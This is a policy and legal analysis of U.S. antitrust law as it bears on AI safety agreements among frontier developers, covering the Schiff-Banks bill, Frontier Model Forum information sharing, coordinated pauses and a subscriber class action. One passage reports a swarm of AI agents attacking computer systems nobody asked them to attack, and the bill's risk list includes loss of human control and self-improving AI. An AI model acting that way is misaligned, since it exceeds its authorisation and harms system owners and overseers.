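# Designing a legislative antitrust safe harbor for AI safety agreements

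## What antitrust law forbids and which AI safety agreements it touches

Antitrust law protects competition between businesses. In the United States, the main federal antitrust statutes are the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act and Federal Trade Commission Act, both of 1914. Their wording is broad, and Congress left the courts to decide, case by case, which practices break them. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are subject to these laws like any other business. This has become awkward because several of the things they might do to make their models safer involve agreeing with a rival. Congress can protect such agreements by statute, and the Schiff-Banks bill, which two senators introduced in July 2026, would protect some of them. How much protection a statute needs to give depends on what the law already forbids. For most safety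 work, the law probably forbids less than cautious company lawyers fear, but it quite possibly forbids many agreements to pause development.

### Section 1 and the need for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (*15 USC 1*) matters most here. It makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Even a bakery's one-year contract for flour restrains trade a little, since other millers can't sell to the bakery until the year is up. Because a literal reading would outlaw such ordinary business, the Supreme Court decided long ago that the Act bans only unreasonable restraints, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its guide to the antitrust laws.

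Section 1 also requires an agreement between at least two parties. A developer that shelves a model because its own tests were alarming does not violate Section 1, even if customers wanted the model. If the same developer shelves the model because a rival has promised to shelve one too, there is an agreement, and Section 1 applies. The agreement does not have to be signed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a Justice Department manual on criminal cases, under which a "meeting of the minds" is enough and the agreement is itself the offense, so prosecutors need not prove that anyone carried it out. Rivals who merely behave alike do not violate Section 1. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint that regional telephone companies had conspired to stay out of each other's territory, because the plaintiffs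 had alleged little beyond parallel conduct.

OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that a promise only to stop competing might pass as one company's own decision. Assisting looks more like an agreement between companies, because the other project presumably has to consent and OpenAI says it will settle the details in "case-by-case agreements".

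A pending case turns on the same point. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly responded with approval the same day. Within a week, paying subscribers had sued all four companies. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself but object to the companies agreeing to do it together. Their complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs must first establish that the essay and the three approving replies amount to an agreement, which is not easy after *Twombly*.

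### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once there is an agreement, a court has two main ways to judge it. One is the per se rule, which covers price fixing. It would apply if the only two roofing firms in a small town agreed not to quote less than $9,000 for a standard roof. According to an FTC speech on trade associations, once such an agreement is proved, the court goes straight to judgment without looking at its actual effects or business justifications. The court would therefore not consider the roofers' arguments that $9,000 is a fair price or that cheaper roofs leak.

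Suppose the two roofers form a partnership instead. They still stop bidding against each other and charge one price, but they also share a crew and can take on jobs that neither could manage alone. A court would apply the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. The FTC's guidance focuses on the nature of the agreement, the possible harm, and whether the restraint is reasonably necessary to get the benefits. Courts judge most antitrust cases under this rule, though they sometimes use a shortened "quick look" version when anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see the harm. The benefits have to be competitive ones, such as a better or cheaper product, and the Supreme Court has refused to accept public safety as a reason for suppressing competition.

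The troublesome category for AI is the output restriction, an agreement among competitors to make, develop or sell less, or to do so later. Courts ordinarily apply the per se rule to these agreements, as they do to price fixing, because sellers who cut supply together can raise the price without ever discussing it. But in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that courts may hold back from the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when an industry can't offer its product at all without some restraints among rivals, such as college teams agreeing on the rules of the game. Courts have almost no experience with pauses in AI development for safety, so a developer could plausibly ask for the rule of reason on the first ground. It might still lose under that rule, as the NCAA did when the Court struck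 down its television plan.

### Who can sue, and for what

The Justice Department can bring civil suits to stop an agreement, and only it can bring criminal charges. Section 1 carries fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual, and up to ten years in prison. If the conspirators' gain or the victims' loss exceeds $100 million, the maximum fine can rise to twice the gain or loss. Every violation is a felony, but the department's policy, set out in its manual for federal prosecutors, is to reserve criminal charges for "naked" restraints among competitors, such as price fixing, bid rigging and the division of customers or territories. A safety pause that companies announce openly doesn't much resemble these. But the policy only guides which cases the department brings, and an executive facing a possible prison term may want firmer protection.

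The FTC, an independent agency with only civil powers, enforces the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition". The Supreme Court has said that everything that violates the Sherman Act also violates the FTC Act, so the commission can challenge the same agreements under its own statute. An exemption therefore has to cover both acts.

State attorneys general can bring federal antitrust cases on behalf of their residents. Most states also have their own antitrust statutes, often modeled on federal law, and state officials and private plaintiffs enforce them. Unless Congress says otherwise, a federal exemption may still allow claims under those state statutes.

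Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits. Under the Clayton Act, anyone injured by a violation can recover treble damages (three times the proven loss), plus court costs and attorneys' fees, according to a Department of Justice leaflet for consumers. They can also ask for a court order against the conduct. The federal government can also recover treble damages when it is the victim, according to the Department of Justice's primer on price fixing. This could matter to companies that sell AI models to federal agencies.

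Few customers would sue over a loss of a few dollars, but a class action lets a handful of named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that in the September 2026 class action, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini want to represent all other paid subscribers to those services nationwide. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. If they can prove even a small loss per person, it becomes a large sum across a national class, and the court then triples it. For a company deciding whether to join a safety agreement, such lawsuits are probably a bigger worry than the Justice Department, and no assurance from the Department can remove that worry.

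### The agreements in question

Felstead's two papers describe most of the safety agreements that frontier developers might make but don't rank them. The table lists them roughly from lowest to highest legal risk.

| Agreement | What the companies do | What a challenger would attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incidents and threat data | Tell each other about safety failures, near misses, attacks on their models and ways around safeguards | Commercial secrets that travel with the safety information |
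| Testing each other's models | Run safety evaluations on a rival's models, or design and run common tests | An early look at a rival's unreleased product |
| Pooling computing power | Share hardware for safety work, sometimes to build a joint model for use in tests | Joint control of a scarce input, and the exclusion of others from it |
| Setting standards | Adopt common methods for testing and governing models, perhaps with certificates for those who comply | Requirements that shut out smaller rivals |
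| Delaying a release | Hold back finished models until they pass an agreed check | An output restriction: customers get the product later |
| Pausing development | Stop work on certain kinds of model until the companies meet a safety condition | An output restriction that also halts research on future products |

The order is only a rule of thumb. A data-sharing arrangement in which companies exchange launch dates would carry more antitrust risk than a modest testing standard that anyone can use.

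AI developers already share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading developers set up in July 2023. Its director told Congress in June 2026 that it had six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole 2026). The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement that all the members signed in March 2025 to exchange three kinds of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The second is threats, such as a group trying to break into a developer's systems. The third is "capabilities of concern", which are signs that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a serious cyberattack, or could act autonomously in dangerous ways. The Forum had spent about a year working with the companies' experts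 and lawyers on the scope of the exchange and its legal protections.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, among other things, through a system it describes as built to ensure antitrust compliance. The Forum also planned a trial with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Most of this sharing seems easy to defend under the rule of reason, because jailbreaks contain no information about prices and fixing them improves the product. Sharing information about capabilities of concern is harder to defend, because competitors can learn from a warning about an unreleased model how far along its developer is.

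Testing raises the same difficulty, because tests before release are more useful than tests after it but carry more legal risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety evaluations on the other's models and published the results. They tested only models that were already public, which mostly avoided exposing commercial secrets but meant that customers were already using the models when any dangers were found. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain the choice. This is a guess, and the companies may simply not have wanted to show a competitor an unfinished product.

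Shared standards raise concerns about excluding competitors rather than exchanging secrets. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan also writes that the authority would reportedly set standards for testing before release and for incident reports, and certify outside auditors. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. If customers or insurers came to require the authority's approval, three large companies would have a say in whether a small competitor could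 sell its models, and a competitor excluded this way would be a much more sympathetic plaintiff than a disappointed subscriber.

The per se rule could realistically apply to agreements to delay or pause AI development. Under a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, if one model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers would also stop work on similar models. Felstead thinks such a coordinated pause could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily treat it as an output restriction. Specialists still disagree about how to treat such agreements. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities is ordinary, procompetitive cooperation or needs special protection.

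### Exemptions and guidance

A statutory antitrust exemption provides that certain conduct does not violate the antitrust laws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does this for companies that exchange certain information about cyber threats. An exemption binds the courts, so it blocks suits by private plaintiffs as well as by the Justice Department. "Safe harbor" is a broader term that also covers weaker protection, such as a statute that leaves the conduct open to challenge but reduces treble damages to the actual loss. Congress has protected some narrow interests in this way. One example, included in the Congressional Research Service's *General Overview of United States Antitrust Law* (2001), is the Soft Drink Interbrand Competition Act.

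Companies often ask for agency guidance along with a legislative safe harbor, but guidance only explains how the Justice Department and the FTC read the law and which cases they are likely to bring. A judge may find it persuasive, but it binds neither the court nor a private plaintiff, and the agencies can withdraw it. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. They are now writing a replacement, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes, and the American Antitrust Institute, or AAI (2026), has urged them to keep the main themes of the old text. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. The agencies have not yet taken a position on AI safety collaborations.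 In September 2026 a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

A statute gives firmer protection, but only for conduct its words clearly cover, because courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly. In *Group Life & Health Insurance v. Royal Drug* (1979), for example, a Texas insurer argued that Congress's exemption for "the business of insurance" covered its contracts setting what it would pay pharmacies for policyholders' drugs. The Supreme Court held that these contracts were not the business of insurance, even though the insurer had made them to run its insurance plans.

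Frontier developers would meet the same problem relying on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects the exchange of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". A report of stolen login details would probably fit, but a report that a new model gives good advice on growing a pathogen is hard to describe as either, however dangerous the model is. Felstead sees some merit in stretching the existing language to cover safety research but still recommends that Congress write an express provision for AI.

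## The proposals before Congress and how they were received

In April 2023, shortly before the Frontier Model Forum was founded, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published twelve tentative ideas for American AI policy. In a few sentences, he suggested a narrow antitrust safe harbor for companies working together on AI safety and security. He thought developers would collaborate more usefully if the rules clearly allowed it, but that lawmakers would have to draft the protection carefully to preserve the basic aims of antitrust law.

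A year later the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argued that without guidance or a safe harbor, cautious company lawyers were unlikely to let ordinary employees of rival developers cooperate much, or even talk. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes this analysis to argue for the Schiff-Banks bill. The article comes from the Law Reform Institute, which had turned the idea into a draft statute, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, in May 2025. The institute later advised the bill's sponsors and has endorsed the bill, so its view is informed but hardly neutral.

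Felstead surveyed the legislative options in November 2025. One was to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), which already gives some protection to joint research. The Law Reform Institute sees little use for the NCRPA here because its notification process suits formal ventures, and researchers who have just found a flaw in several companies' models won't have one. The Schiff-Banks bill instead follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and borrows its central wording, that the protected conduct "shall not be considered a violation" of the antitrust laws.

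Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, seems to have moved the idea from think tanks to Congress. Early in 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that Chinese developers were distilling their models on an industrial scale. In April the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against it. Then Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, testified that American models had once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months. He said the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it at all. Congress was probably more receptive to a complaint about Chinese copying than to a general worry about AI safety.

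### The Schiff-Banks bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 5105, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced the companion bill, H.R. 9914, in the House the same day. The House bill went to the House Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914* (2026). Senate antitrust bills normally go to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then dies and would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

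The bill exempts two kinds of conduct from the antitrust laws. Companies may exchange information or assistance about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", and they may agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce such a risk. Before starting a joint delay, they must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice that names the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The department may not make the notice public. If someone sues, the exemption is an affirmative defense, so the companies must plead it and prove that they acted in good faith and for practically no purpose other than addressing the risk. If they fail to prove this, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction. Even if they prove it, the court can stop the conduct if the Attorney General shows that it is reasonably likely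 to increase the covered risks overall.

The definition of a covered risk does much of the work. It has six parts:

- theft, distillation or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
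- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above
- vulnerability to unauthorized access that could lead to one of these harms or that benefits one of the four countries

### The attempt to use the defense bill

Schiff and Banks had already tried a faster route, the annual defense authorization bill, to which senators often try to attach smaller proposals. On 13 July, ten days before they introduced S. 5105, they filed an earlier version of it as an amendment to the defense bill for fiscal year 2027, S. 4784. According to that day's Congressional Record, the Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which means that it was on file for a senator to call up later, not that it was rejected. The Senate did the same with more than a hundred other amendments that day.

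In September, Gold (2026) reported for Semafor, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defense legislation earlier in the year. The exemption later dropped out of the bill. It could still return, because the House and Senate usually settle the bill's text in December, and their negotiators can restore provisions.

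The amendment and the bill share most of their wording, but the sponsors made several changes in those ten days.

| Point | Amendment of 13 July | Bill of 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| What the delay clause protects | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for a delay or limit | Coordinating on the delay or limit, or agreeing to it |
| Who receives the notice | The Attorney General | The head of the Antitrust Division |
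| Distillation | Appears only in the definition of unauthorized access | Also appears in the list of covered risks |
| Critical infrastructure | Counts effects on "national economic security" | Leaves these out |
| Self-improving AI | Must create a "reasonable risk" of another listed harm | Must create a "substantial risk" |
| What must have a security purpose | The information or assistance | The whole action |

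The change to the delay clause matters most. Suppose two developers had discussed holding back their next models for three months and then done so. The amendment would have protected their discussions if they met the other conditions. But a plaintiff could have argued that the promise to hold the models back was an ordinary output restriction, which the amendment didn't mention. Courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, so the argument might well have worked. The bill, by contrast, protects the agreement itself, so the sponsors widened the protection here, though they narrowed some of the risks that can justify it.

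### How the sponsors presented it

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the press release announcing the bill, is mostly about Chinese espionage. It describes a "narrowly tailored" safe harbor for sharing threat information and coordinating defensive measures, and cites reports that Chinese actors used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract millions of interactions from American models. The release mentions coordinated responses to a loss of control over advanced AI, but not that companies could agree to delay a model or stop training one.

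The release quotes an unusually broad group of sixteen supporters. They include the Heritage Foundation and the America First Policy Institute, both on the right; the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode AI, which campaign on AI risks; and a health-sector group that shares information about cyber threats. Google, the only frontier developer among them, says the bill would help companies collaborate on standards and benchmarks as well as threats. Perhaps the most useful endorsement for the sponsors came from Gail Slater, a former head of the Antitrust Division who now works on competition policy at American Compass, a conservative think tank. Slater acknowledged that rivals who share information can harm competition but called the exemption "well crafted to minimize this concern".

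These endorsements show wide support for letting companies share information about attacks. They are weaker evidence of support for coordinated pauses, because most discuss only espionage, threat information or joint defenses.

The Law Reform Institute has been more open about the delay clause and gives two examples of how companies might use it, one of which concerns distillation. A developer with a powerful new model can slow copying by first releasing it only to trusted partners, as Anthropic did with a preview of its Mythos model. But if three companies have comparable models and one sells access to anyone, a Chinese developer can distill that one. The limited release works only if all three companies agree to it, and a court could treat such an agreement as an output restriction.

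The other example concerns government testing. A 2026 executive order asked companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with new frontier models before release, after officials had reportedly considered 90. Several companies might be willing to allow 90 days but unwilling to lose two months to a competitor that allowed only 30. They could solve this problem by all promising 90 days, if antitrust law let them. Both examples involve short delays with a definite purpose and are fairly easy to sympathize with, but the bill's wording would also cover much longer delays.

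### What Amodei asked for

The debate changed in September, when Dario Amodei published the essay that prompted the consumers' class action. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that developers had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities because AI had become good enough at building AI that progress had sped up drastically since the summer. He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

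The essay proposes three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Last, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Amodei says that pacing means only taking enough time to make models safe and have outsiders confirm it, not halting training or technical progress.

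Antitrust law becomes relevant at the second step. The essay says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs in the class action cite both remarks.

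Altman's position is less bold than it sounds if OpenAI means to slow down alone, which needs no waiver, but OpenAI would be taking the full legal risk if it slowed down together with its rivals. Amodei's remark is awkward because publicly asking for permission can make a company's conduct look unlawful without it. A request for a statute can therefore help a plaintiff before Congress acts.

### The administration's answer

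Within days, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson became the first senior antitrust official to react publicly. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026), a Reuters report, covers his remarks at Georgetown University on 15 September. Ferguson said that when companies ask Washington for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". New rules would keep challengers out, and the exemption would let existing companies cooperate. Ferguson, who did not name Anthropic, said "Everyone should be deeply suspicious", but stressed that this was his personal opinion and that the president would set AI policy.

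The Trump administration called AI companies' bid for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company. The companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for the exemption, which would allow a coordinated slowdown. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that President Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown and had attacked Anthropic.

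Some Senate Republicans were also hostile. Two responded on the day of Ferguson's speech, and a blog post by Mark (2026), *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*, presents their comments as a rebuke. That is weak evidence of the party's opinion, and Banks, who sponsored the bill, is also a Republican. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request a ruse, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself.

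The White House wanted safety commitments from AI companies, provided that it was involved. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Such commitments hardly restrict competition and probably need no antitrust exemption. But a president's signature would not protect companies from antitrust liability if they also agreed to delay their models. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up gasoline prices pointed out that federal officials had known about their buying program and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorized the officials to grant any.

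### A broad waiver and a narrower bill

Ferguson and the administration were responding to a request for a broad waiver. Ferguson's reported remarks don't mention the Schiff-Banks bill, and the objection applies only partly to it, since the bill imposes no regulations that could keep new companies out. The administration had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. An official could consistently support the information-sharing half of the bill and oppose a slowdown.

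The delay clause makes the two proposals harder to separate because it covers limits on development and training as well as release. The bill's list of risks includes AI that improves itself and AI that people can no longer control, which are roughly Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. Developers who agreed to restrict research on self-improving AI might therefore qualify if they gave notice, named the risk and could later prove their purpose. A looser agreement to slow progress in general would have more trouble qualifying. For example, Amodei also counts serious economic disruption among the dangers of AI, but the bill does not cover it. Companies that slowed down partly to give workers time to adjust might fail the requirement that practically the whole action serve a security purpose.

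This is a political problem for a sponsor as well as a drafting one. Supporters who signed up in July to stop Chinese distillation may not want to defend a clause that opponents can describe as September's slowdown waiver. A sponsor could drop the clause and keep a bill about sharing threat information. That bill would be easier to pass, but it would leave the agreements with the highest legal risk as exposed as they are now.

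Amodei has since put more weight on regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, describes the second step as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. It outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and pacing the frontier. If Congress set a speed limit itself, companies would need no antitrust exemption to obey it, because they would be following the law rather than agreeing with one another. They might still need one to agree on anything stricter than the law required.

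## Deciding whether a statute is needed

Even if nobody abuses it, a safe harbor takes away some customers' right to sue and gives rivals a reason to meet. Before protecting an agreement, a drafter should therefore ask whether it is likely to be illegal now. If it is probably legal, the drafter should ask whether fear of antitrust law is keeping companies from making it anyway, and if so, whether something short of a statute, such as agency guidance, could solve the problem. The answers differ a good deal for information sharing, joint testing and coordinated delay.

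### What the law probably allows already

Courts judge most exchanges of information between competitors under the rule of reason, and worry mainly about those that help the competitors raise prices or cut output. Sharing information to stop fraud has a particularly good precedent. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), builders had been ordering cement for the same job from several manufacturers at a guaranteed price, then demanding all of it if the market price rose. The manufacturers compared contracts to catch these builders, and the Supreme Court found nothing illegal in this.

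Distillation through fraudulent accounts is a fairly similar problem. According to a think-tank list quoted in Just Security, the useful evidence includes account details, network origins, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts (prompts converted into codes that companies can match without reading the originals). None of this has much to do with prices. The antitrust risk rises if the companies also agree to cut off a suspicious customer, because a plaintiff could call that a group boycott. It is safer for each company to receive the warning and decide for itself whether to act.

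Joint testing is also reasonably defensible under current law, and the NCRPA already guarantees the rule of reason for much joint research. The companies can reduce the main danger, an early look at a rival's product, by having an outside tester report only the safety findings. Common standards for those tests can also be lawful, but that depends partly on how the companies set them. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. The Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity. It also said safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps out biased interests.

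Coordinated delay is much harder to defend, though its design makes some difference. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes an arrangement between separate decisions and a formal pact. Each developer would sign its own contract with the same auditor, which would test the models and trigger the pauses. A court might view this more favorably than a formal pact, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Commitments, verification and penalties for leaving make a pause more likely to hold, but they also give a plaintiff good evidence of an agreement.

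### Why safety is a weak defense

The natural defense of a coordinated pause is that it protects the public. The main obstacle to that defense is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so a town that wanted a bridge could not compare engineers' prices before choosing one. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public.

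The Supreme Court needed no elaborate study of the industry to see that the ban restricted price competition. It then held that the rule of reason allows only arguments about a restraint's effect on competition, not every sensible argument in its favor.

The society's argument failed here because it claimed that competition was dangerous, not that the ban made engineers compete better. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and judges could not reopen the question for one profession. The Court therefore did not need to find out whether lower prices actually led to bad engineering. It added that people who think competition harms a particular industry should take the argument to Congress, which can grant an exemption.

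Developers who say that racing one another makes them skimp on testing are making almost the same argument as the engineers. The developers might have better evidence, but a court could refuse to weigh it. Persuading a court to apply the rule of reason instead of the per se rule would not solve this problem, because the limit on justifications applies under the rule of reason too. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court also declined to excuse restraints on the ground that they served important social aims other than competition.

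A developer would do better to argue that a delay improves the product. If one jailbreak worked on every leading model, for example, a joint two-week delay to fix it might give customers a safer product. That argument gets weaker as the delay gets longer, and it hardly applies to an agreement to stop research.

Courts have treated professional standards more leniently in one line of cases. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, draws three conditions from these cases. A professional body must issue the standard, the standard must not directly affect price or output, and its purpose must be to correct a market failure, such as clients knowing much less than the professionals they hire. For example, in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), a dentists' association had restricted advertisements about discounts and quality. The Supreme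 Court rejected a shortened analysis of the restrictions because patients find dental work hard to judge, and the restrictions might have protected them from misleading claims.

The paper suggests that a professional body for AI engineers, comparable to the American Medical Association, could forbid its members to build unsafe AI. It claims only a "colorable argument" for judging the ban under the rule of reason, and doesn't predict that the ban would survive that review.

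This is very different from a pause agreed by four companies, because they are not a professional body and a pause directly affects output. The market failure is also different. A patient may be unable to judge a filling, but the patient is the one harmed if it is bad. A person who dies in an epidemic that someone engineered with an AI model may never have used the model. Felstead thinks the scale of such risks, and the fact that they fall on outsiders, might persuade a court to be more charitable toward monitored pauses triggered by a failed test. But harm to outsiders also makes it harder to present safety as a benefit to customers.

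### The evidence that companies are holding back

The best evidence of deterrence comes from Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum. On 4 June 2026, he testified under oath before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from discussing how to counter distillation (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). His testimony is unusually specific because he identified a conversation that did not happen and explained why.

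It is also narrower than supporters of a safe harbor sometimes suggest. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under existing antitrust and export control law, especially about distillation. He did not ask for an exemption, though he said he would refrain from advocating specific policies, and the Forum has a policy against lobbying. If lawyers are worried about violating export controls by sending sensitive technical information to a foreign employee, an antitrust exemption won't reassure them.

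The reports about in-house lawyers are less specific. Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane, who wrote the Just Security article and developed the Law Reform Institute's draft statute, say that employees of some leading developers often blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns at off-the-record meetings. They don't specify how many employees said this or what the employees had wanted to share. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 warning about cautious legal teams was a prediction and wasn't based on a survey.

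Schnabel and Crane do give a plausible explanation. Antitrust advice depends heavily on the facts, so a lawyer can't easily give researchers general permission to call their counterparts at other companies. A busy researcher who expects weeks of legal review may not bother to ask. Startups have fewer lawyers, so getting advice may be even harder for them. This kind of deterrence would leave almost no record, because people rarely document calls they decide not to make.

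OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also suggested for years that antitrust law hinders cooperation on security. They may be right, but they would benefit from an exemption, and antitrust law gives them a polite excuse for not helping a rival. Schnabel and Crane themselves accept that competitive pressure and personal rivalries also hinder cooperation.

Almost all of this is testimony from interested parties. The developers fund the Forum, would receive the exemption, and employ the people who complain about the lawyers. The Law Reform Institute helped the bill's sponsors. The Institute for Law & AI has no obvious commercial stake, but it offered a forecast. The developers may still be telling the truth, and only they know what their lawyers told them. A congressional committee could test their account by asking each developer, in confidence, for examples of what employees proposed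 to share, what the lawyers advised, and whether the exchange went ahead in another form.

The companies' conduct suggests that antitrust law has deterred them from cooperating on safety only partly, if at all. Six of them signed the Forum's sharing agreement, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models, and three companies are planning a standards body. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Antitrust fears may well have narrowed what the companies share, especially about distillation. There is much less evidence that the law has prevented joint testing. The companies might keep unreleased models from one another even if sharing them were legal.

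Developers' legal fears about pausing are hard to separate from their commercial ones. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all developers to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. Felstead attributes this to developers doubting that their rivals would follow. Anthropic has since said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. An exemption would let developers find out whether they could agree on terms, but would not make them trust each other.

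### The September 2026 class action

The subscribers' class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, makes the fear of private lawsuits concrete. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They filed it on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California, and want treble damages, a court order against the slowdown and a jury trial.

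According to Stan, the plaintiffs rely entirely on press reports and executives' public statements, and cite no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They say the companies made their agreement in public, with Dario Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. Three days after the essay, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

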